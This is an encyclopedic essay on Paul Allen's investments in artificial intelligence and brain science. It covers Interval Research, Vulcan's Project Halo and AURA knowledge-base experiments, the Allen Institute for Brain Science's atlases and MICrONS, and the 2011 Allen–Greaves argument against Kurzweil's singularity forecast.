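# Paul Allen and artificial intelligence: Vulcan, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and the Allen Institute for AI

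## Paul Allen's interest in minds and machines

Paul Allen (1953–2018) was an American programmer and investor who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates in 1975. From about 2002 until his death he spent several hundred million dollars on research into intelligence. Part of the money went to computer programs meant to reason about science, and a larger part went to maps of mouse and human brains. The main ventures were Project Halo, which ran from 2002 to 2013, the Allen Institute for Brain Science, founded in 2003, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), which opened in 2014. Both institutes still exist.

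### Microsoft, the fortune and Vulcan

Allen grew up in Seattle, the son of a university librarian and a schoolteacher. He met Gates in 1968 at Lakeside School, where the pupils had a teletype connected to a distant mainframe, according to HistoryLink's *Allen, Paul (1953-2018)*. In 1975 the two wrote a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair 8800, an early computer kit for hobbyists, and formed a partnership to sell it. The company owed its success to a 1980 contract to supply the operating system for IBM's first personal computer.

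Allen left Microsoft before most of its growth. In September 1982 doctors diagnosed him with Hodgkin's lymphoma, and by then he and Gates were quarrelling constantly. He resigned on 18 February 1983 but kept his shares and a seat on the board. When the company went public in 1986, Allen owned about a quarter of it, and he was soon a billionaire.

In the same year he and his sister Jody founded Vulcan Inc. to manage the money. Vulcan ran both his investments and his philanthropy, and it could hire scientists and start a project before a separate institution existed to house it. The brain institute began this way. Allan Jones, who later led it, joined Vulcan in April 2003, when the plan was to fund a consortium of university centres around the country. Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science* (2012) recounts that Allen dropped that plan about a month later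 because he thought the work would be too hard to coordinate across many sites. He wanted one building in Seattle. Few public funders could have changed course so quickly, and the episode shows how much depended on Allen's judgement. Project Halo ran inside Vulcan for its whole life, and AI2 grew out of it. After Allen's death Jody Allen reviewed Vulcan's many projects and cut staff, and by 2024 the company had changed its name to Vale Group.

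### From library books to Interval Research

Accounts of Allen's interest in thinking machines usually start with science fiction. As a boy he read novels in which robots ran households, performed surgery and rescued people, and he imagined them as future companions and advisers. He told this story in a Washington Post feature when he was 62, excerpted by the University of Washington's computer science department in *Paul Allen’s $500 million quest to dissect the mind*. He was already paying for an AI institute by then, so he may have remembered the story as neater than it was. In an interview from late 2003, he recalled weekends in the university's Suzzallo Library and named books on science, aviation and early computers, but none about robots. He did have a real interest in science fiction, though, and opened a museum devoted to it in 2004.

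In a 2003 interview, University of Washington Magazine's *Paul Allen's ties to the UW run deep*, Allen said he was "particularly interested in how the brain works" and in what the human genome might reveal about the brain's anatomy and function. When he discussed the future of computer science, he listed artificial intelligence, language processing and speech recognition, and added that knowledge of the human brain could improve computing. So he was already connecting his two lines of research by the year he founded the brain institute. The occasion for the interview was a new computer science building at the university, to which he had given $14 million.

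Before 2002, Allen's biggest venture in computing research was Interval Research, a laboratory in Palo Alto, California. He founded it in 1992 with David Liddle, a veteran of Xerox PARC, the research centre that developed much of the modern graphical interface. Interval's staff worked mostly on consumer technology and new media rather than AI, and its best-known offshoot, Purple Moon, made computer games for girls. But some of the staff had worked in AI before or did so later. Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that carried out typed English instructions about a set of toy blocks. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, later helped to create Caffe, a widely used software package for training neural networks.

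Interval's *Video Rewrite* (Bregler, Covell and Slaney, 1997) is a good early example of software that works from data, as no one had to write rules for how a mouth moves. It used existing film of a person speaking to produce new film in which the same person appeared to say something else. The program first divided the old soundtrack into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, to link mouth images to sounds. It then divided the new soundtrack in the same way, picked mouth images from the old film to match the new sequence of sounds, and fitted them back onto the face. Where the old film lacked a sound, the program looked for a close substitute, which is often easy to find because sounds such as "b" and "p" look the same on the lips. History of Information's *Video Rewrite, Origins of Deepfakes* credits the program as the first system to fully automate this kind of facial reanimation.

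Interval also had a project in computational genetics, which used computer models to study evolution and human populations. In August 1997 Stanford News reported that the project was moving to Stanford University with $2 million from Allen's foundation. This was an early case of Allen paying for computing applied to biology, though the sum was small by his later standards.

Allen closed Interval on 21 April 2000, two years short of the ten he had promised. In a report that Farber (2000) circulated as *A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down*, John Markoff of the New York Times called the effort a failure and wrote that 30 of the 50 remaining employees would get offers from a smaller broadband group under Allen's investment firm. Salon's *Money for nothing* (2000) was harsher, putting the cost at $100 million and listing the return as a few failed start-ups and "a few unknown patents". Salon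 undercounted the patents, of which there were more than 300, but it was right about the products and the secrecy. Interval told outsiders so little that the magazine could only guess at what else its staff had made.

Allen later thought that he had been too indulgent with Interval. His next research projects were much easier for an outsider to judge, because Project Halo tested its programs with an exam and the brain institute put its data online for anyone to use. He may have drawn these lessons from Interval, but that is a guess.

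### What Allen wrote in *Idea Man*

Allen published his memoir, *Idea Man*, in April 2011. He had worked on it during chemotherapy for a second cancer, non-Hodgkin lymphoma, diagnosed in 2009. The first half covers his youth and Microsoft, and the second gives roughly a chapter to each of his later ventures.

The book's discussion of machine intelligence is mainly about the "Digital Aristotle", Vulcan's name for a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, answer new questions and explain its answers. Knute Berger's 2011 Crosscut review, *Allen takes a hard look at himself and others*, describes Project Halo at that point as an attempt to program a machine to teach college-level biology. Allen wanted computers to organise and analyse information so that people could make the leaps of intuition, and said he was not trying to solve consciousness.

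Unlike the robots he read about as a boy, a Digital Aristotle needs no body, desires or inner life. It has to contain the knowledge in the textbook, combine two or three facts that never appear together there, and show its reasoning. A tester can check all of this with an exam, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness. The division of labour also assumes that people would keep doing the creative step, which was easy to assume in 2011.

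In September 2013 GeekWire reported on a public conversation in which the scientist and author Gary Marcus asked Allen how close anyone was to building Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Allen replied that they were very far from it. He still called making a conscious entity one of the most fascinating questions there are, and said he was happy to be "on the periphery of these things" and to "set the table" for others.

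In the chapter "Mapping the Brain", Allen compares the work to the mapping of the human genome. Researchers would draw up an atlas of the brain, connect it to the genes, and give the results away. He thought that the real benefits might take 50 years to appear, and that only a government or a very rich patron could start something on that scale. He also writes about his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease and would not live to benefit.

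His mother's illness may have strengthened Allen's plan for a brain research project, but it did not start it. *Minding Paul Allen*, Adam Keiper's review of the memoir for Philanthropy Roundtable, dates her diagnosis to 2003 and says that it gave Allen "added impetus". Allen had already gathered 21 scientists on his yacht in 2002 to discuss what such a project might do. Keiper also argues that Allen paid for whatever intrigued him and had no general theory of improving the world, while Berger sees a man driven by the wish to change it, influenced as a child by the Seattle World's Fair and public television. Keiper's view seems to fit the research on intelligence better, since Allen talked about it mostly as a set of fascinating questions. The memoir does not settle the matter, and Keiper complains, with some reason, that it contains no overall assessment of Allen's giving.

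### Two routes to understanding intelligence

"In a way, it's a strange kind of race," Allen said at the 2013 event, referring to whether anyone could build an intelligent machine before finding out how the brain produces intelligence. He did not know which would happen first and was investing in both efforts.

The engineer's route is to choose a task that takes intelligence in a person, such as passing a science exam, and build a system that performs it. The system doesn't have to work the way people do, just as an aircraft doesn't need feathers. Around 2000 there were two main ways to build such systems, and the difference between them matters for all the research Allen funded.

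With **hand-written knowledge**, people write facts and rules in a formal language, forming a knowledge base from which a program draws conclusions by logic. Suppose the knowledge base contains the fact that copper is a metal and the rule that all metals conduct electricity. When asked whether copper conducts, the program applies the rule to the fact and answers yes. It can also explain its answer by printing the fact and the rule. But it can't tell whether a copper wire conducts unless someone has also written that a copper wire consists of copper and that an object conducts if its material does. Textbooks leave out such knowledge, which people supply without noticing, but a knowledge base needs many thousands of these entries.

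In **learning from data**, the programmer supplies examples and a model with many adjustable numbers instead of writing rules. The model produces an answer for an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats, often millions of times. A model trained on enough handwritten sevens will recognise a new one, though no one has defined a seven. The method works well on messy material such as speech and images, but the knowledge is spread across the numbers and hard to read, and the model may fail badly on anything unlike its examples.

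Around 2000, whether machine learning or hand-written knowledge looked better depended on the task. Learning was already ahead in perception. Commercial dictation software relied on statistical models of speech, and banks used trained neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. These networks were tiny; LeNet-5, a well-known one from 1998, had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. No learned system could work through a chemistry problem and justify the answer. Programs with hand-written knowledge could, at least in narrow fields, so they were the natural choice for a machine meant to explain its answers.

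Systems built on hand-written knowledge had a worrying record. Companies had bought many rule-based "expert systems" in the 1980s and found them expensive to maintain. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand, had begun in 1984 and was still far from finished. Vulcan's decision to start Halo with hand-written knowledge was reasonable for the task, but it relied on someone finding a way to reduce the cost of writing it all.

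Allen was slow to give up this way of thinking. At the 2013 event he still hoped to encode part of a biology textbook so that people could question it. He called this "an extremely hard problem", because even following the evening news uses a huge part of the brain. A year earlier, a neural network trained on more than a million labelled photographs had won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin.

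The other route starts from the brain, the one system that everyone agrees is intelligent. Researchers list its types of cell, trace how they connect and record what they do, hoping that the principles will become clear. This approach is attractive because a solution certainly exists, but a list of parts doesn't explain how the brain works. An atlas of gene expression shows where each gene is active. This can be very valuable to someone studying a disease, but a programmer can't learn from it what the tissue computes. Allen hoped that brain research would eventually help computing. Even if it didn't, the brain institute could still be worth its cost because its work could help disease research, a second purpose that his AI projects lacked.

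### Main commitments to AI and brain research

- **1992–2000:** Interval Research, at a cost of about $100 million. Only a small part of its work concerned AI.
- **2002–2013:** Project Halo, run and paid for by Vulcan.
- **September 2003:** $100 million to found the Allen Institute for Brain Science.
- **March 2012:** a further $300 million for the brain institute. By September 2013 GeekWire put his total commitment to it at $500 million.
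- **September 2013:** the launch of AI2 under Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. The institute opened in 2014.
- **February 2018:** $125 million for AI2 over three years, including a new project on common sense. Allen died that October.

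## Vulcan's Project Halo, 2002–2013

Project Halo was Vulcan's attempt to build the Digital Aristotle that Allen later described in *Idea Man*. Vulcan wanted the program to tutor students, answering their questions and fitting its explanations to their level, and to help scientists with research outside their own speciality. Unlike a search engine, it would have to work out answers that nobody had written down.

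The project began in October 2002, with Oliver Roup and Noah Friedland as its first leaders, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. Allen is the second of 22 authors on the 2004 *AI Magazine* article that presented the first results, though how much of it he wrote is unclear.

### An exam in chemistry

Vulcan first wanted to find out how good the existing technology was. It chose the AP (Advanced Placement) exam, a US test of first-year college material that pupils take in high school, with scores from 1 to 5. The exam had clear marking rules, and anyone could understand the result. Vulcan picked chemistry because a program could answer many of the questions without interpreting diagrams or reasoning about uncertain facts, which were both hard problems. It decided against physics partly because physics relies heavily on diagrams. The test covered 70 pages of a college textbook,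 on the quantities involved in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. By one analysis, those pages contained nearly 100 chemical laws.

Three teams took part. SRI International, a research institute in California, led one with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The others came from Cycorp, the company that develops Lenat's Cyc, and Ontoprise, a German software firm. Each team had four months to write its knowledge base. Vulcan kept the time short so the teams would have to rely on their existing technology. It privately expected the exam to expose that technology's weaknesses.

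The SRI team brought in four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws for the engineers to encode. Ontoprise used no chemists. Its engineers encoded the textbook first, then tried the sample questions that Vulcan had released. Their encoding covered only about 30% of the questions, and they raised this to about 70% by using the questions to revise it. It seems that even a careful encoding of the text left out much of what a student needs to use it.

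Vulcan then locked the three systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions, half of them multiple choice. The systems did not have to read English, so the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into logic by hand. Because the teams could have added information that helped their systems, a committee checked that a student fluent in both languages could not infer more from the formal version than from the English. Every answer needed a written justification, even for multiple-choice questions, and three chemistry professors marked each answer separately for correctness and for the quality of its explanation.

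### One answer, from rule to explanation

One question gave the concentration and pH of an acid solution and asked for the acid constant, Ka, which measures how readily the acid gives up hydrogen ions in water. If HA stands for the acid, some of it splits into hydrogen ions, H⁺, and a remainder, A⁻. The constant is Ka = [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA], where square brackets mean concentration in moles per litre (M). The solution was 0.2 M and its pH was 3. Ontoprise's system had a rule for this kind of problem, which amounts to three steps:

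1. By definition, pH = −log[H⁺], so a pH of 3 means that [H⁺] is 0.001 M.
2. Each molecule of this type of acid releases one H⁺ and one A⁻, so [A⁻] is also 0.001 M.
3. Ka is therefore 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2, or 5 × 10⁻⁶.

As the system worked, it logged the rules it used and the values it put into them. It then ran a second round of inference on the log to produce the explanation. Engineers had already written an English template for each important rule, with gaps for the numbers, and the second round selected the right templates and filled them in. The result looks like a student's worked solution, though it gives the formula for Ka first and explains the pH afterwards. One grader complained that the logic of some answers ran backwards in this way.

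The calculation also contains an approximation that the explanation leaves out. If 0.001 M of the acid has split, only 0.199 M is left whole, but the program divided by 0.2. Chemists routinely make this approximation, and here it changes the answer by about half a percent. All three systems failed badly on another exam question, which asked why such approximations are acceptable and when they lead to serious errors.

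### What the pilot found

Most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, with the SRI team slightly ahead. The organisers compared this to an AP score of 3, slightly above the human mean of 2.82. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a summary by the Texas members of the SRI team, notes that a 3 earned college credit at some leading universities. But the comparison is generous, because it extrapolates from 70 pages to the whole AP course and because human candidates, unlike the systems, read the questions for themselves.

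The programs' explanations scored lower than their answers. SRI's explanations were the best. SRI's and Ontoprise's programs both used sentences that people had written in advance, while Cycorp's composed its own English. Some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages and buried the chemistry under trivial steps.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others because it drew on Cyc's general knowledge, but the organisers could measure no benefit from this. The SRI team clearly won even the questions that called for a little common sense, which should have favoured Cycorp. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped that a big enough store of everyday knowledge would make each new subject easier to add. It was a limited test of Cyc, though, since the engineers may have failed to use what was already there.

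The most interesting failures came on questions about the systems' own methods. One question gave the acid constant of phenol, a very weak acid, and asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution. The usual calculation gives about 7.4, which would make the solution slightly alkaline, and the question asked what had gone wrong. The calculation ignores the hydrogen ions from water, which in this case outnumber those from the acid. To explain the error, a program needs knowledge about the method and its limits as well as the ability to do the calculation. All three systems even failed to explain the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of it. They had the relevant facts but no procedure for comparing them.

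The organisers put the cost at about $10,000 a page for each team, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Semantic MediaWiki also reports that the main cause of errors was the engineers' poor understanding of chemistry. Vulcan hoped to solve both problems by having scientists write the knowledge bases themselves.

### AURA: scientists as authors

The second phase began in January 2004. UT-Austin compared the plan to the arrival of programming languages such as Fortran, which let scientists write their own programs without knowing how the machine worked. The university argued that, with the right tools, chemists would be just as eager to write down their field's knowledge for computers.

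Mark Greaves joined Vulcan in 2005 and led this work as director of knowledge systems. He came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had a Stanford doctorate in philosophy, with a special interest in logic and how sentences get their meaning. In Xconomy's *Vulcan's “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, he said that a 2006 test had produced scores of about 40% on AP questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and that the cost had fallen from $10,000 to $100 a page.

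In this phase, SRI, Boeing and the University of Texas built a program called AURA. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. A domain expert, someone trained in a science but not in writing knowledge bases, started with an electronic copy of the textbook. To encode a passage stating that all cells contain ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, a biologist would underline the important words, and AURA would suggest matching concepts from its knowledge base. The biologist would then draw a graph with a box for the cell, a box for the ribosome, and a line between them labelled "has part". AURA would turn the graph into a logical rule that every cell has at least one ribosome as a part.

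Engineers had supplied a library of general concepts, such as moving and attaching, and a fixed set of labels for the lines. AURA also drew some conclusions that nothing in the knowledge base proved. For example, if an expert marked two water molecules in a graph as the same molecule, AURA treated their matching parts as the same too. These conclusions were rarely wrong, and they spared the experts from spelling out many details that a human reader would take for granted.

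Experts could also mark a feature as enough to identify something. A biologist could record, for example, that any cell with a nucleus is a eukaryotic cell, the kind found in plants and animals. One AP-style question describes a cell seen under an electron microscope that has a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and asks which of four types it probably is. To ask AURA this question, a person had to use simplified English, with short sentences and a limited vocabulary. They would leave out the microscope, list the cell's parts, and ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option. For the first option, AURA created an imaginary cell with those parts, applied the rule about the nucleus, and answered that the cell was eukaryotic.

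The rewritten question is easier than the original. Two of the original's four options are "eukaryotic cell" and "plant cell", and a plant cell is eukaryotic, so a student has to choose the more specific of two true answers. The rewritten version asks four yes-or-no questions instead, which leaves that choice to the user.

### How well AURA did

An outside contractor, BBN Technologies, ran the final tests for Vulcan in 2008 and 2009. AP teachers wrote new questions, and other AP teachers marked the answers. In each subject, one expert who had worked closely with AURA's developers for months built the main knowledge base. The table shows how these knowledge bases did on all the new questions.

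| Subject | Textbook pages | Share of AP syllabus | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |

The physics figure comes from a chart. Gunning and colleagues say in their text that biology and physics both scored more than 40%, but the chart is probably right, because it has a separate bar for each subject instead of grouping them together.

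All three scored roughly 70% to 80% on questions that the experts had been able to use while building their knowledge bases, far higher than on new questions. In chemistry, the expert had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the known questions, and AURA could not store the step-by-step procedures that some chemistry problems need. These results make it hard to argue that AURA had mastered even the limited material it covered.

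The tests of newcomers were more encouraging, at least in biology. Nine people, most of them graduate students or graduates, had 20 hours of training and then about 120 hours to build a knowledge base. BBN and SRI picked the 50 test questions in each subject to suit AURA's abilities. One of the better newcomers in biology scored 21%, then reached 60% after another 180 hours, or 300 in total. An experienced expert who had only 120 hours also got 60%, and the expert who had spent about 600 hours got 76%. People could clearly learn to use AURA, though the steep improvement comes from one person on favourable questions.

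These hours also cast doubt on Greaves's figure of $100 a page. At 300 hours for 44 pages, each page took nearly seven hours, so $100 would pay about $15 an hour. For the knowledge base that took 600 hours, it would pay about $7 an hour. Greaves was talking about an earlier test that used students, and he presumably left out the cost of developing AURA. The cost per page had certainly fallen a great deal, but perhaps by less than he said.

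A team at an organisation in India got the best result. The organisation sent two knowledge engineers to SRI for training, and they went home and taught three biologists, who divided up the same biology pages and combined their work. Their knowledge base answered 75% of all the new questions, compared with 47% for SRI's own expert. But SRI's expert had already put these questions to AURA, and AURA's developers gave the Indian engineers constant support early on. The team may have learned something about the questions that way, so 75% is best read as an upper estimate.

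All of these scores also depended on human help. AURA couldn't interpret diagrams, so people had to enter any knowledge in them by hand. It couldn't handle ordinary English either, and users often needed several attempts to find a wording it accepted. The people asking the questions knew the right answers and could tell when AURA gave one. In one biology comparison, inexperienced questioners beat the experts by 20 percentage points, largely because they took shortcuts and asked simplified questions that needed less reasoning. Gunning and colleagues attributed this to poor experimental control.

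Nobody tried to make the program read the textbook. Gunning and colleagues explain that they expected enough difficulty without adding language understanding to the project. They also thought that no automatic method could capture a text precisely enough for AP questions, or handle the calculations and diagrams in physics and chemistry. They were probably right about the methods of the time, but their choice meant that someone would have to be paid for every page of every book.

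### The textbook that answered questions

Vulcan chose biology for the next step, an electronic textbook called Inquire. In 2010 it began to encode all of *Campbell Biology*, a standard college text. By the time Communications of the ACM reported on the project, four biologists in India had encoded 40% of the book. Vulcan called them its "knowledge factory" and planned to expand the team to 18 and finish by the end of 2013. Early on, the hope was that scientists would volunteer for this work, but Vulcan was now hiring them.

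Inquire ran on an iPad. A student could highlight a passage and choose from suggested questions or type a new one. Benton's *The intelligent textbook that helps students learn* gives the example "what does a protein do?", which Inquire converted into a query about the function of a protein and looked up in a map of about 5,000 concepts. Questions no longer had to be in AURA's simplified English, but Inquire answered only certain kinds, such as what structure something has or how two things compare.

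Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Inquire Biology*, tested Inquire on community college students, who did better with it than with a printed or ordinary electronic copy of the book. The Cite's *Botlike Book Can Fetch Answers* (2013) reports that 72 students in three equal groups read for an hour, did homework for 90 minutes and took a 20-minute quiz. The average quiz score was 88 with Inquire, 81 with the printed book and 75 with the ordinary electronic version. The homework averages were 81, 71 and 74 respectively.

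Inquire came first on both the quiz and the homework, which is a good sign. But each group had only 24 students, and the two ordinary versions of the book swapped places between the quiz and the homework, so gaps of several points may be partly chance. The study also covered a single session, so it didn't test whether the students remembered more a month later. Students with the full version asked 520 questions, more than 20 each. Only 59 of the 194 different questions were asked by more than one student, so a fixed list of frequent questions would have missed most of what they wanted to know.

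The larger doubt was about cost. Richard Baraniuk, an engineering professor at Rice University, was working on a rival textbook that used machine learning to analyse students' answers. He told Communications of the ACM that Inquire's goal was right but that 50 more books "will require an enormous investment in time and money". Greaves agreed that Baraniuk's method was cheap, but replied that Inquire, unlike Baraniuk's textbook, could answer questions about the material. Both men had a point, since Baraniuk's software did not explain biology on request and Vulcan had not yet finished one book after about two years.

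### Other offshoots and the end of Halo

Vulcan also paid for research on kinds of reasoning that AURA lacked. One result was SILK, a language for rules that hold by default but allow exceptions, which are common in biology. Another group worked on reasoning about processes. *Modular Action Language ALM* (2015) explains that the Digital Aristotle could at first answer questions only about things that stay the same. The group used its language, ALM, to encode the stages in which a cell grows and divides (the cell cycle), so that a program could work out what would be true after each stage.

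Halo money also went into Semantic MediaWiki, software that lets wiki editors store facts in a form that programs can search. One of its founders, Denny Vrandečić, went on to lead the development of Wikidata, a shared database of facts for all the language editions of Wikipedia. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Data Revolution for Wikipedia* (2012) announced €1.3 million to start it, half of which came from an "Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence". This was a forerunner of AI2 that Allen had set up in 2010 to fund other people's research, with Greaves as vice president. Wikidata has probably reached more people than anything else connected with Halo. Its volunteers do roughly what Vulcan had hoped scientists would do, but they mostly enter single facts, which are much easier to write than the rules for solving a chemistry problem.

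Project Halo ended in 2013, the year Allen launched AI2. The simplest explanation is that the new institute took over its goal. Peter Clark, who had worked on Halo since the chemistry pilot, moved to AI2. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues still described their exam-taking program, Aristo, as a step towards Allen's Digital Aristotle.

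## The Allen Institute for Brain Science and the 2011 essay on the singularity

While Halo's teams were encoding textbooks, Allen was spending much more on brain research. By 2013 he had committed $500 million to the Allen Institute for Brain Science, five times his founding gift of 2003.

The institute's first project was to find out where in the brain each gene is active. Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each cell copies only some of them into RNA, which largely determines what kind of cell it is. Laboratories could already find one gene's RNA in a slice of tissue, but each did this in its own way for the few genes it studied, so their images were hard to compare. Allen paid for one team to map every gene with the same method.

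### Making the mouse atlas

The team chose the mouse because its brain is small and most of its genes have human counterparts. The work went as follows:

1. Technicians froze the brain of a 56-day-old male mouse and cut it into slices 25 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs.
2. They made a probe for one gene, a strand of RNA that pairs with the gene's own RNA and sticks to little else. A chemical treatment then left a dark dye wherever the probe had stuck.
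3. Automated microscopes photographed the slices in enough detail to show single cells.
4. Software aligned the photographs to a common 3D map, so that a position meant the same place in every animal, and measured the dye at each point.
5. The team repeated all this for the next gene, and eventually for about 20,000.

Each gene needed only one slice in every eight, so researchers could map several genes with one brain. The institute finished the atlas in 2006 and put it online for free. *Genome-wide atlas of gene expression in the adult mouse brain* (Lein, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2007) reported that about 80% of the genes were active somewhere in the brain, most of them in fewer than a fifth of its cells. Someone who suspects that a gene plays a part in epilepsy can use the atlas to find out in minutes where the gene is active, instead of doing weeks of laboratory work.

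The atlas is much less useful to someone who wants to know how the brain computes. It shows dead tissue, so it doesn't record any signals. It doesn't show how cells are connected either, and two cells with the same active genes may have quite different connections. Because the team marked one gene at a time, often in different animals, the atlas can't directly show which combination of genes a single cell uses.

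### From genes to circuits

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who had worked on consciousness with Francis Crick, joined the institute from the California Institute of Technology in 2011. The $300 million that Allen pledged in 2012 paid for a ten-year plan, and the institute began to record from living brains and trace their connections. It concentrated on the mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. This was a sensible choice because experimenters control what the animal sees, so they know the input to the circuit.

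Researchers used mice with an added gene that makes neurons glow when active. They put a small glass window in each mouse's skull and filmed the neurons through a microscope while the mouse watched moving stripes, photographs and a clip from Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*. De Vries, Lecoq and colleagues sorted nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice by what each neuron responded to (*A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization of the mouse visual cortex*, 2020). The largest group did not respond reliably to anything on the screen. Textbook accounts of the visual cortex, which describe neurons that each detect a feature such as an edge at a certain angle, evidently leave out a great deal.

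The institute's best-known wiring diagram came from MICrONS, a project with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University. Its results appeared in April 2025. The Baylor team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched films. The Allen team then cut the same piece of brain, about a cubic millimetre, into some 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. The Princeton team used neural networks to trace the cells from slice to slice. The diagram contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. People still have to correct the tracing by hand, and had done so for only a small share of the neurons when the results came out.

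MICrONS is valuable because it combines wiring and activity data from one animal. Researchers used it to show that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even when they are in different layers or areas. This is a real rule about the circuit, though a modest one for a project of this size. The name stands for "Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks", and the US intelligence research agency that funded it hoped that studying the cortex would lead to better methods of machine learning. So far, machine learning has mostly helped neuroscience instead, since the project could not have traced so many cells without it.

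In 2026 the institute turned towards treating brain disease. Its maps of cell types could help fairly directly. Some stretches of DNA switch genes on in only one type of cell, and researchers can put one of these switches and a useful gene into a harmless virus. The virus may enter many cells, but the gene works only in the chosen type. Allen had always hoped for medical benefits, so the change fits his original purpose, though it takes the institute further from the question of how a brain produces intelligence.

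### "The Singularity Isn't Near"

Allen set out his views on that question in an October 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review, written with Mark Greaves, who had led Halo. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that machine intelligence would far outrun human intelligence by about 2045. The essay's opening includes the writer Vernor Vinge's image of machines as far above people as people are above their cats and dogs.

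Kurzweil based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which technology improves exponentially and each advance speeds up the next. As The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) recalls, he expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time. Allen and Greaves replied that this was an extrapolation from the past and would hold only until it stopped holding. The rest of their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

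1. Faster hardware is not enough, because a singularity also needs much better software.
2. Writing that software requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. The complexity brake slows this understanding down, so it will not arrive in time.
4. There will therefore be no singularity by 2045.

This version slightly oversimplifies the essay. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into more steps and lists two alternatives to fully understanding the brain that Allen and Greaves considered: copying a brain in detail and building something equivalent from scratch. They thought both were unlikely by 2045, but the second turned out to matter most.

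Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within about a week. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read the book, which he said he had written specifically to answer such objections. Some of his more substantial answers address particular premises of Allen's essay.

### Faster hardware and better software

Allen and Greaves were right that speed alone would not be enough. Nobody could have turned AURA into a language model by running it on a bigger computer. Kurzweil replied that software improves quickly too. He pointed to a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for another 43,000. The example is striking but narrow, because everyone knew what counted as a solution to that problem,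 while in 2011 nobody could say what would count as one for general intelligence.

Learning from data weakens the premise more than Kurzweil's example does. When a model learns, the computer does much of the work of producing the software, and more computing power allows a larger model and more training. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about three million times as many as LeNet-5 in 1998. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. People still had to invent its basic design, the transformer, so hardware alone was not enough, but it replaced far more human insight than Allen and Greaves had expected.

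### How well the complexity brake has held

Allen and Greaves argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to revise what they thought they knew. They saw this in brain research. In a passage that The Dish quotes, they wrote that the closer researchers looked, "the greater the degree of neural variation we find".

In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), Koch illustrated the problem by counting the ways to group the parts of a system. Three parts can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all together, or as any one of three pairs with the remaining part alone. Ten parts can be grouped in 115,975 ways. A single synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, so nobody could ever check every possible grouping.

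Living systems tend to be modular: the parts within a module interact mostly with each other. If the ten parts form two modules of five, each module has only 52 possible groupings. A biologist can study each module separately and then study how the two fit together, for a total of about a hundred cases. The strength of the complexity brake therefore depends on how cleanly the brain divides into modules and whether researchers can find them.

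Kurzweil argued that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, because the plan for it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, and that roughly half of this is relevant to the brain. A brain in which evolution had designed every circuit separately would need vastly more.

The institute's later work partly supports both sides. In 2023 its researchers sorted the cells of the whole mouse brain into about 5,300 types by their active genes, which is far more variety than a computer chip has. But a mouse brain has roughly 100 million cells, so each type has about 20,000 cells on average, the sort of repetition Kurzweil expected. His argument still has a gap, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. For example, the program that trains a language model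 is short, but nobody fully understands the resulting model.

Mapping has become much faster. In 1986, after more than a decade of work, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The MICrONS sample is about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one, but no one had anything close to it in 2011.

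Theory has moved much more slowly. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram was published, nobody can reliably use it to predict the worm's behaviour. Some of the best predictions of activity in the mouse visual cortex come from a neural network that MICrONS researchers trained on recordings. It can forecast how neurons will respond to new films but doesn't explain why they respond that way. The complexity brake therefore seems to slow understanding but to have little effect on data collection. AI Impacts fairly objects that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of progress that could show whether brain science would reach a given point by a given date. The same objection applies to this reading of the evidence.

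### Intelligence without a theory of the brain

Even a strong complexity brake would not delay the singularity if engineers could build the software without first understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves compared copying a brain to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, they wrote, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

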